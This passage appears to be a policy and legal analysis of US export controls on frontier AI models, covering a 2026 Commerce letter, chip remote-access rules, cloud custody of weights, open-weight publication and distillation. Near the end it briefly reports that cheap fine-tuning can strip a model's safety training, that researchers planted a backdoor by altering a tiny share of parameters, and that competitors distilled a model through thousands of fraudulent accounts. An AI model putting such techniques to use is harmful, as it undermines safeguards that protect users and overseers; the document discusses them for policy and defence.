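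Rozenshtein suggests a more promising approach, treating individual answers as the controlled technology. The regulations already restrict some equipment and software for cyberattacks, along with information needed to develop or use them. Suppose that Fable, running in Texas, writes a working exploit for an unknown software flaw and sends it to a user in Germany. Information has then left the country, so there is no need to decide whether the user received the model. Export law could apply if an American engineer emailed the same exploit to Germany.

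The theory fits a few answers well, but it cannot easily justify the letter. Lutnick named the two models without specifying any kind of answer. Most requests to Fable have nothing to do with hacking, and even an answer about a software flaw may repeat public information. The regulations also exempt some cybersecurity technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. To justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, the factual question on which the two sides disagreed.

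A rule about answers would give those filters a new legal role. Anthropic now blocks an exploit because it considers the request dangerous. Under Rozenshtein's theory, it might also have to decide whether an answer needs an export licence for Germany, and do so automatically for millions of users. That would be difficult, but it would target the danger much more precisely than a ban on foreigners.

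The regulations also let Commerce restrict services even when nothing is exported. Section 744.6 limits what Americans may do to support military intelligence services in listed countries, and its definition of support includes performing a service. Commerce could have used this section to forbid Anthropic to serve Chinese or Russian military intelligence, including through front companies. That order would have had a much firmer legal basis, but the section would not have provided one for an order covering every Canadian.

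Sanctions law looks less useful. The Treasury Department already forbids some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which sets a precedent for restricting services. But that act protects the exchange of "informational materials", such as books and films, and a developer could argue that a model's answers qualify. Harvard Law Review concludes that neither legal regime squarely supports what Commerce did. On the published arguments, Commerce's claim to authority over weights is fairly strong, its claim over certain answers is plausible, and its claim over all use of a model is weak.

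### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion's developers include Canadians working in Canada, and the company said that losing Fable had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

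Legion argues that Commerce exceeded its powers under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argues that Fable and its answers are protected informational materials. This second argument matters mainly if the government invokes emergency powers instead, because Lutnick's letter relied on the export statute.

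The export statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual law on judicial review of government agencies. Legion therefore probably cannot win by showing that the decision was hasty or badly reasoned. It has to show that Commerce acted outside the statute or violated the Constitution. The argument that access is not an export qualifies, because it concerns what the statute allows Commerce to control.

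No ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* appears to have been reported. The government can argue that the case became moot when Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. American courts don't always accept this argument when the defendant could resume the conduct, and Lutnick expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls. But a judge may prefer to avoid a difficult national security question now that Legion has its model back. If the court dismisses the case as moot, the next developer to receive such a letter will have no more legal certainty than Anthropic had.

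### Customers and staff

The letter made no distinction between people who use a model and people who handle its weights. The table compares the letter's literal effect with BIS's earlier approach, assuming the weights stay in the United States.

| Person | What they receive | Under the June letter | Under BIS's earlier approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian in Toronto using Fable | Answers | Licence needed | No export of the model |
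| American in Toronto using Fable | Answers | Licence needed, because Canada is a foreign destination | No export of the model |
| Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco using Fable | Answers | Licence needed | No deemed export |
| The same Canadian, working on the weights at Anthropic | Weights | Licence needed | Probably a deemed export; licence needed if the weights are controlled for Canada |

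An Anthropic employee who only types questions into Fable is in the same position as a customer. An engineer who can load, copy or alter the weights could take away the whole model, so the case for licensing that engineer's access is much stronger. Such a rule would affect few people outside the company, but it could badly disrupt work inside it.

Governments have usually avoided this. The January 2025 rule exempted most permanent employees of American and allied companies. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technologies from the deemed export rule because it worried about the effect on American business. The letter of 12 June contained no such exemption, and Anthropic's foreign staff had to wait two weeks for one. Rozenshtein warned at the time that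 a control like this could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

A permanent nationality rule would require a laboratory to record every employee's citizenship and immigration status, keep controlled weights on separate systems, and apply for licences before foreign engineers could join certain projects. An engineer who shared a screen or handed over a debugging task might accidentally make a deemed export. American chip companies already get licences for foreign engineers, so the system is workable, but a licence that takes months is of little use to a team that produces a new checkpoint every few hours. Rozenshtein fears that foreign researchers would go elsewhere, which would weaken the American lead that the controls are meant to protect.

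Nationality is also a crude guide to whom a laboratory can trust. A Chinese citizen with permanent residence could keep working on the weights, while a British citizen on a work visa could not. An American employee who wanted to sell the weights would need no licence to work with them. Vetting individuals and limiting what each can copy would protect better against theft, although officials can apply a nationality rule quickly to everyone.

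Customers would have to check nationality too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. An American bank might employ hundreds of foreign citizens who use the model through a shared company account. If the bank also used the model to answer its own customers' questions, it would have to decide whether those customers counted as users.

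### Renting chips from abroad

Congress has considered whether remote use should count as an export, though mainly because of chips. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items covered by the export regulations. The bill was still a proposal in mid-November, according to WilmerHale, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it.

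Critics of the June letter cite the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have this power. This isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. But BIS itself had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought the statute had to change. If the bill became law, it could apply to hosted models as well as chips, but BIS would still need a controlled item. The control list no longer has an entry for model weights, so BIS would have to write a new one or restrict particular models by letter.

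The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule on remote access to chips without waiting for Congress to act. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS released the text. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the rule would prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they had been renting time on them in places such as Malaysia and Singapore.

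The rule adds section 744.24 to the regulations. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another embargoed territory. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). At the efficiency assumed earlier, that many chips would need about ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the rule leaves Chinese companies enough computing power for smaller projects but not for frontier training.

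A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence from BIS if it starts renting too much computing power to a Chinese company. Those already doing so have 90 days to get one. Suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese-owned, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. BIS also claims that its rules have forbidden such rentals since 2023, when it restricted chip exports "for an entity" based in China, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Few companies seem to have read the 2023 rule that way.

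The November rule does not establish that using a hosted model is an export. BIS applied the new duty to chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers abroad, and restricted what the holder may do with them. According to WilmerHale, even this appears to expand BIS's authority, because it regulates a service provided by foreign companies. To control remote use of a model hosted in Texas, BIS would have to go further, since neither the chips nor the weights need leave the country.

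The rule would be a better precedent for copies of weights held abroad. If weights were a controlled item, BIS could let a developer send a copy to Dublin on condition that the operator did not serve certain customers from it. Sending the weights would be an export by any definition, so nobody would have to argue that each of the model's answers was also an export.

A threshold based on computing power would not suit hosted models, however. Such a threshold makes sense for chip rental because training a large model takes thousands of chips for months, and renting a few does little harm. But a hosted model may need only a few chips and less than a minute to produce a dangerous answer. A rule on model access would therefore have to depend on who the customer is and what they ask for, and a developer would need to know both.

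The rule also requires a licence when companies use remote computing to train or supply models that they provide to Chinese-based companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppose a company in Shanghai pays for answers from an American model hosted in Malaysia. If the developer reserves 800 H100s for that customer, the arrangement looks much like renting the chips to the customer. If the customer shares the machines with thousands of others, it is much harder to say how much computing power it has received, or whether the developer has "supplied" it with a model at all. The rule does not define remote access, so a cautious developer would ask BIS before signing the contract.

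## How do custody rules work when models run in commercial clouds?

A company that buys a closed-weight model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft can usually choose where the model processes its data, but not where copies of the weights are kept. The developer and the cloud operator decide that, mostly in confidential contracts. The region settings they advertise apply to prompts and answers, so a government will learn little from customer documentation about which countries have copies of a model.

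### Who puts the weights in a region?

The same model can reach customers by several routes, with different companies in charge. Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through all three big clouds. Anthropic's *Data residency* lists two versions on Google Cloud, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google. Amazon operates the Bedrock service, and Anthropic cannot enter the accounts there that contain its models. Microsoft's Foundry service offers Claude on machines in the company's Azure cloud.

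These arrangements give the developer different degrees of custody. Where Anthropic manages the service, its own engineers presumably load and delete the weights, and the cloud operator supplies the machines. On Bedrock, Anthropic has to rely on Amazon to delete a copy, and some of Amazon's staff can probably read the weights unless Amazon has built its systems to prevent it. The difference matters little while the two companies agree, but a government that wanted a model removed from a particular country would need an order that bound both.

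Customers can also help move weights. By default, a model on Bedrock is available only in the region and account where it was created, according to AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026). Customers can copy some customised models to other regions, and must copy a shared model to a region before using it there. Suppose a German manufacturer fine-tunes a closed model in Frankfurt and copies the result to São Paulo. If the copy contains the full weights, the manufacturer has triggered what would have been a reexport under the January 2025 rule. If it contains only an adapter, the base model must already be in São Paulo. A rule on weights would have to specify whether the manufacturer or Amazon is responsible.

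### What does a region setting promise?

Anthropic's `inference_geo` setting determines where the model runs for each request. Anthropic says the default, "global", allows inference in any available location. Choosing "us" restricts inference to the United States and, on newer models, costs 1.1 times the standard price.

A separate setting controls where Anthropic stores customer data, and in May 2026 the only option was the United States. A customer on the default setting could therefore have its files stored in the US while a machine in another country processed its prompts. Enterprise subscribers can switch on US-only inference for everyone in their organization, but Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* says this does not affect where connected services such as Slack process data.

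The cloud operators offer similar choices. AWS's *Regional availability by models* describes three for Bedrock: processing in a single region, in any region within a larger area such as the EU, or anywhere in the world. Amazon adds no surcharge for routing requests between regions, and for some models the worldwide option is cheaper. Google used to offer Claude customers either one region or the whole world. Tao Li, a Google engineer, announced an option that pools several regions within the United States or the EU, so that requests can go to whichever of them has capacity.

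None of these settings limits where the weights are. When an American bank selects "us", Anthropic processes the bank's requests on American machines, but any copies in Europe stay there and serve other customers. A European region setting requires a copy in Europe. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* guarantees that storage and processing remain in the region the customer selects, which is possible only if the weights are there too. Google's pooled option probably requires even more copies, since each region in the pool has to be able to run the model.

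### Two residency rules and nowhere to run the model

Running a model requires the prompt and the weights to be on the same machines. A data residency rule, which keeps customers' data in their own country, can therefore conflict with a weight residency rule, which keeps the weights in the developer's country. Suppose German law required a hospital to process patient records in Germany, and American law prohibited an American developer from keeping copies of its weights abroad. The hospital could not run the model on those records anywhere without breaking at least one of the laws.

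Real data laws are often less strict than this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data outside the EU but does not generally require the data to stay there. Many customers still insist on local processing, either because it is their own policy or because they expect the law to tighten. They could accept processing in America if they had to, but they could also switch to another provider.

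In principle, a developer could split the model, with half of its layers in Frankfurt and half in Texas, so that neither site had a complete copy. This would be very slow, because a model writes one token at a time and each token depends on a pass through every layer. If a signal takes 0.12 seconds to cross the Atlantic and return, a 1,000-token answer would take two minutes longer. With ordinary hosted access, the customer waits for the round trip only once. The intermediate results sent from Frankfurt to Texas might also reveal a good deal about the patients.

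Confidential computing can protect either party. The hospital could send encrypted records to a sealed chip in Texas, or the developer could send encrypted weights to a sealed chip in Frankfurt. In either case, the operator is not supposed to be able to read what arrives. But the records would still be processed in Texas, or a copy of the weights would still be in Germany, so the technique helps only if lawmakers care more about who can read the material than where it is.

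### Four designs

The home state could require developers to serve all users from within its borders. Alternatively, it could let them send copies of the weights to listed allies, to sealed hardware whose keys stay in the home state, or to sites it has licensed individually.

| | Serve from home | Listed allies | Sealed hardware | Licensed sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Up to about 0.2 seconds more per exchange | Small for customers in or near allied countries | Small | Small near a licensed site |
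| Cost | More power and chips at home; some customers lost | Some customers lost outside the allied countries | Suitable chips and key servers | Inspections and paperwork |
| Outage risk | Domestic failures and cut cables affect everyone | Lower, with copies in several countries | A site stops if it cannot get keys | High if no backup site has a licence |
| Legal control | Home state alone | Shared with friendly hosts | Home state controls keys, host controls machines | Home state sets conditions, host can still seize |
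| Theft risk | Fewest sites to guard | More sites, similar protection | Low for remote theft, higher if a state has the chip | Depends on the inspections |

Serving every customer from the home country adds only a fraction of a second to each exchange. Abu Dhabi is about 13,000 kilometres from Texas, and light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip takes at least 0.13 seconds. Cables don't run straight, so 0.2 seconds is more realistic. That delay is negligible for a written answer, but an AI agent that exchanged messages 300 times with software in the customer's office would take a minute longer, which might matter if the whole job took five minutes.

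Serving all customers from a single pool at home can also save machines, because customers in different time zones are busy at different hours. Suppose American customers need 1,000 machines by day and 400 at night, and Asian customers need 600 by day and 200 at night. With separate sites, the developer needs 1,600 machines. If America's day is Asia's night, a single pool needs only 1,200. This saving helps explain why operators charge less for worldwide routing than for a guaranteed region. But all 1,200 machines would draw on the American grid, and the developer would lose every customer that has to process its data elsewhere.

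With a list of approved allies, most European customers, including the Frankfurt bank, would be served locally. A ministry in Abu Dhabi would have to send its prompts to Europe or America if the Emirates weren't on the list. The main weakness is that a government may list a country as a diplomatic reward, with little regard for how well that country's data centres protect weights.

If it works, sealed hardware comes closest to giving both governments what they want. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference, and found that the technology for fifteen was already in commercial use. He rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the machines itself. Google nevertheless sells a version of its closed Gemini models that runs in the customer's own building, even with no outside connection, so at least one large developer already accepts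 some of this risk. But a machine without a connection can't receive daily permission from Texas, so it can't give the home state a daily veto.

Licensing individual sites lets officials examine the guards, staff and network before a copy leaves. It could easily become slow, because a developer with 40 foreign sites and three new models a year would need 120 approvals a year if each copy required its own. Licensing a site once for a class of models, with repeat inspections, would be better. A licence for one building would be of little use in a pooled region, where the operator moves work among several buildings.

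Site licences can make outages harder to manage. Jesse Marks told EnterpriseAM that when a strike hits an AWS site, the work moves to another data centre, typically abroad. If that centre has no licence for the weights, the developer has to serve customers from its home country until the damaged site recovers, and customers bound by data residency rules may lose access to the model.

For models already on wide sale, sealed hardware in allied countries seems the best compromise, because the chip protects the weights from ordinary thieves and an allied host is less likely to attack it. A developer could serve a newly released model only from its home country for the first few months, while testers learned how dangerous it was. Most customers would wait a fraction of a second longer per request, and the developer could still send copies abroad later, which is much easier than recalling them.

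### Does encryption take a copy outside export law?

The EAR already exclude some encrypted transfers from the definition of an export. Under section 734.18, which BIS added in 2016, a company may send or store technology or software abroad without exporting it if four conditions hold:

- the content is unclassified;
- the company uses end-to-end encryption;
- the encryption meets a specified federal standard or is equally effective;
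- nobody intentionally stores the file in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo.

"End-to-end" means that the content stays encrypted from the sender's security boundary to the intended recipient's, and that no third party gets the means to decrypt it.

A backup can meet these conditions. An American developer could encrypt its weights in Texas, store the file with a cloud operator in Dublin and keep the only key in the United States. BIS has treated weights as technology, and the exclusion applies regardless of what the technology does, so the backup should qualify. It would not qualify if the cloud operator also managed the key, as operators commonly do for their customers' convenience, because a third party could then decrypt the file. Nor would it qualify if the file were stored in Shanghai, because of the embargo.

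The exclusion does not cover a copy that serves customers, because it applies only while the file is encrypted and the machines in Dublin have to decrypt the weights to run them. Section 734.19 also prevents exporters from avoiding the rules by sending the encrypted file first and the key later. Anyone who sends a key knowing that it will release controlled technology needs the same authorisation as for sending the technology itself.

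A developer that used sealed hardware could reply that there is no release, because the key goes to a chip that decrypts the weights in a protected area, and no foreign person sees them. BIS could answer that a company can export something without showing it to anybody, and that a usable copy of the model is now in Ireland. BIS has the better argument if the operator's staff can read the machine's memory. If they can't, the regulations are unclear, and a careful developer would ask BIS for an opinion before relying on the exclusion.

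This has little practical effect while American law doesn't control any specific weights. It would matter again if BIS restricted a model by letter, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under that letter, Anthropic could probably have stored a new encrypted backup of Fable in Dublin without a licence, but it would have needed one to start serving the model from that backup.

### Who may bring chips into the Emirates?

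The most detailed recent American permissions for AI infrastructure abroad concern the United Arab Emirates. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the country into Country Group A:5, which gets the most generous licence exceptions in the EAR, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026). But BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips and exempted only particular recipients, named in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

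| Recipient in the Emirates | Terms for advanced chips and servers | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence; state-owned companies and contractors excluded | No end date |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | 6 April 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | No end date |
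| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund | Licence needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably | No end date |
| Other companies | Licence needed, unless BIS approves the company | Depends on the approval |

Anthropic is not on the list, so it would need a licence or BIS's approval to install its own advanced chips in the Emirates. It could presumably still rent machines there from a listed company.

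BIS approved companies rather than individual data centres. It left the addresses of G42 and Core42 blank and explained that the address column only helps exporters identify the companies. A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS weighs the company's ability to comply with export rules and its record of doing so. The rule doesn't require particular guards, network limits or staff checks at a data centre. This makes it much quicker to use than site licensing, but officials may never inspect the building where the chips end up.

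G42 and Core42 got the least secure terms. To keep their status beyond 6 April 2027, they must become US companies by then or apply through the same process as everyone else. BIS did not define "US companies". June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that becoming one could mean moving their headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing their shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring. The rule does not order the companies to return chips they have already installed, so its leverage comes from future deliveries.

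Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, received permission last year to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, as did G42. But Humain still has only a licence, which the US government can revoke for a particular product or user. Revoking a licence puts some pressure on a chip buyer, because it will want the next generation. It would put less pressure on a holder of model weights, which could refuse to delete its copy and keep a working model. Only the wish for newer models would give the holder a reason to comply.

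The Emirates rule does not mention model weights. OpenAI could bring chips into Abu Dhabi without a licence, and the rule did not restrict which models it loaded onto them. In July the controls of January 2025 were probably still in the regulations, although BIS had stopped enforcing them. The American government had approved G42 for the machines, but under those controls BIS would have presumed denial if a developer had applied to send G42 a covered model, because the Emirates were not among the listed allies.

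That contradiction ended on 19 November, when BIS deleted the weights controls. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS also removed the authorisation for approved foreign data centres, which had set the security conditions for storing weights, but kept the licence requirement for chips in the Emirates and its exceptions. The new limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies apply to those chips even if their current holder had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). However, the holder needs no licence to accept a copy of an American frontier model.

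BIS could attach conditions on weights to the permissions it already gives. For example, it could let an approved company receive chips without a licence only if the company stored closed weights on separate machines, limited outgoing data and reported every copy. This would be easier than restoring the old control, because companies already want these permissions. It would not cover weights on older chips or on chips outside American control.

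### Do sovereign clouds change who has custody?

For customers who want more than a region setting, some providers sell a "sovereign cloud", which they promise will be run by local people, usually through a local company, to limit foreign control. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, has its own management and staff who live in the EU. Amazon designed it to keep working if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology. AWS's draft documentation for its sovereign cloud includes Bedrock, its AI model service, so Amazon evidently plans to offer models there as well as storage.

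Local staff reduce some risks to the customer's data. An administrator in Seattle cannot look through a German ministry's files if only staff in Germany have the passwords. But Amazon still owns the European company, and the CLOUD Act may apply to data that an American parent controls. Whether the parent controls it would depend on how the companies are set up, and a court might have to decide. S3NS is better protected from the CLOUD Act because its controlling owner is French, although it depends on Google for software updates. Many countries also have little choice of foreign operator. When Richardson and colleagues compared American and Chinese operators by investment, they found only American operators in 26 countries, only Chinese operators in eight, and both in five.

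The same features have the opposite effect on the weights. Local staff who have the passwords can also obey a local order to copy the model. An American order to withdraw a model may fail if the service keeps running when America disconnects it. In June 2026 Anthropic could comply with Washington within hours because it could cut off its own customers. If a copy had been in an isolated sovereign cloud, Anthropic would have needed European staff to cooperate.

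A sovereign cloud could use sealed hardware so that its staff could run the model but not read its weights. But if the chips needed regular permission from Texas, the customer would again depend on America, which it was paying to avoid. The two governments could share control of the key, so that neither could start or stop the model alone. A deadlock would then leave the customer either without a model or with one that nobody could withdraw.

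A sovereign cloud is also more exposed to local disasters because it has fewer places to move its work. After the strikes of March 2026, Amazon's ordinary customers in Bahrain could recover from backups in other countries, but a ministry that had forbidden copies outside its borders could not have done so. Developers will probably be most willing to put older models in such clouds, since losing control of one would harm them less. A customer that wants a newer model that nobody abroad can switch off therefore has a strong reason to look for weights it can download.

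## What happens to custody once weights are published or imitated?

According to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Until then, Moonshot could choose who ran the model. Now anyone who downloads the weights can run, copy or alter them without asking, and those copies would still work if Moonshot took its own offline. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, stresses that nobody can recall a model after release.

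The developer also loses control of how the model behaves. Microsoft and Nvidia warn in a joint paper that anyone holding the weights can remove a model's safety training (reported in Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which as few as ten hostile training examples, costing less than 20 cents, undermined a model's safety training. The researchers did this to a closed OpenAI model as well as an open one, which Gomes takes as evidence that the weakness isn't peculiar to open models. But OpenAI can respond by closing its fine-tuning service or banning a customer, and a developer has no such control over a copy that has been downloaded.

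Downloaders also have a custody problem, because they may not know who has changed the file. Help Net Security reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting back door in a model by altering about 0.02 per cent of its parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia advise checking the file's cryptographic signature before testing the model's behaviour.

### Why export law stops at publication

The Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Posting a file on a public website is normally enough to qualify for this exclusion. Licensing decisions depend on who will receive an item and how they will use it, which nobody can establish when anyone can obtain it. Without the exclusion, a professor might also need a licence to discuss a library book with a foreign student.

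BIS can make exceptions. It has kept some published encryption software under control, and since 2020 it has required a licence to post certain files for 3D-printing guns. The gun rule is probably the closest precedent for a control on publishing weights, since it too covers files that a machine uses directly. A similar rule could stop an American developer from posting a new model, but it would not recover copies that people had already downloaded.

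Publishing weights also makes a model's answers harder to control. According to Just Security, the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers, and all of them produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data about weapons. If a user in Hamburg runs a downloaded model instead of one hosted in Texas, the information is generated in Germany, so nobody has exported it.

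### Where export controls can still act

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who now works at the institute, nevertheless argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can work if they are applied at the right chokepoints. His main examples, according to Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, are the supply of computing power and services that help people customise models. He expects controls on the weights themselves to face legal and practical obstacles, and he expects open models to stay widely available whatever the United States does.

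Limits on computing power work best against large-scale use. Under the rule of November 2026, a data centre can rent up to about 750 H100 chips to a Chinese company without a licence. Those chips have 60 terabytes of memory, which could hold more than thirty copies of Kimi K3. That might be enough for a large business but not for a country. The limit hardly affects a criminal group, which needs only one copy, and that fits on a single server.

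Customisation services are easier to regulate because they have staff, premises and paying customers. Suppose an American consultancy fine-tunes Kimi K3 to help a foreign navy design torpedoes. The original weights are public but the new version is not, and American arms export rules already require a licence for helping to design the weapon. But a user who only wants to remove the safety training doesn't need a consultant.

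Critics doubt that the benefits of controls outweigh their drawbacks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for dropping controls that fail to achieve their aims and for keeping open models available so that defensive tools can spread. An article in Just Security predicts that export controls on open models will be porous, and proposes deciding how to release each model according to its risks instead. Gomes argues that restrictions push users towards smuggled chips and uninspected providers. He cites an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

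At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, which would need well over a year to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Smuggling on that scale could supply many users of open models, but it would be a slow way to train a new frontier model. The case therefore supports Khawam's focus on computing power, at least for training. Gomes proposes building checks into the chips, so that anyone may hold the weights but the hardware can verify how they run, though most chips already in use lack such checks.

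### Are weights speech?

A rule against publishing weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which requires people to get official permission before publishing. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, told the Commerce Department that it might have to tailor any restrictions on open models to comply with the First Amendment.

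The argument rests on encryption cases from the 1990s, when the government controlled encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, but the State Department would not let him release the code or his paper about it. He sued and won. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also found that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection.

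The panel's opinion has no legal force, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government settled before the rehearing. Other courts adopted its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for decoding DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

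Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment does not generally protect publishing weights. Programmers read source code, but even an expert cannot read billions of numbers, whose main use is to make a machine do something. Publishing weights does convey information about the model, but Rozenshtein responds with the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Giving someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. He makes an exception for someone who publishes weights as a protest. He also accepts that people may have a right to use models, but points out that most can do so over the internet without having the weights.

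Rozenshtein seems right about weights in general, but his last point is weaker since June 2026, when a government letter led to Americans losing hosted access to two models. If a government blocked both publication and hosted access, nobody outside the developer could get the model's answers. Bartholdi (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects those answers because Americans have a right to receive information.

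If a court treated publishing weights as expressive conduct, it would probably apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* explains that the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and may restrict speech no more than that interest requires. A ban on publishing models that can write working exploits might pass, but a ban on publishing every model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be harder to defend, because many of those models may be harmless.

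Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for courts to decide. The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and justify any ban, and judges to rule promptly. For weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security could publish its criteria, decide within 30 days and go to court if it wanted to refuse a license.

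The June letter to Anthropic included no comparable safeguards. It gave no specific reasons and allowed 90 minutes to comply. Such safeguards would help a licensing system survive if a court later decided that weights were speech. They could be too slow if a developer was about to publish something dangerous, so officials would also need the power to order a short delay, with a hearing within days.

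### What the encryption controls achieved

In the early 1990s, companies could easily get permission to export encryption software only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke one message from Netscape's web browser by trying keys for eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Netscape had a 128-bit version for Americans, but many of them used the 40-bit version too.

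The controls therefore delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for several years, which presumably helped American intelligence agencies. They did not stop people who looked for strong encryption from getting it. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Later in the decade, supporters exported its source code as a printed book, which the rules allowed, and scanned it into a computer in Europe.

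In January 2000 the government dropped most restrictions on ordinary commercial encryption. Foreign companies were already selling strong products, American companies were losing sales, and online shops and banks needed better security. The court cases added to the pressure. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak versions made under the old policy.

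The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* uses this history to warn against prohibiting a technology because some people misuse it. The comparison is strongest where a foreign competitor such as Moonshot gives away an equally good model, because American controls then cannot make such models scarce. It is weaker on cost, since a good programmer could write strong encryption from a published paper, but only a few companies can train a frontier model. Kimi K3 is also too large to export as a book, because it would fill 1.4 billion pages at 2,000 numbers a page.

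### Learning a model from its answers

A competitor can acquire some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, without ever having the file. It sends questions to the model it wants to imitate (the teacher), records the answers, discards poor ones and trains its own model (the student) to produce the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

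Here x is the question, y<sub>t</sub> is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token given the question and the earlier tokens. The loss falls as the student gets better at predicting the teacher's answer.

A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would come to about 8 gigabytes of text and, at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, would cost $50,000. They would pass in under two hours through a 10-megabit-per-second limit meant to stop thieves from taking the weights. A lower limit would also stop the developer from serving its customers.

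Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so an individual account would not necessarily look suspicious. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, publicly accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models, according to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

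In January 2025, DeepSeek tested how well distillation works by training a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples made with its much larger R1. The smaller model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. A model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, solved 47 per cent. DeepSeek had the advantage of seeing all of R1's reasoning, whereas developers of closed models often hide their models' reasoning from customers. A distilled model may also do much worse on subjects that its training questions did not cover.

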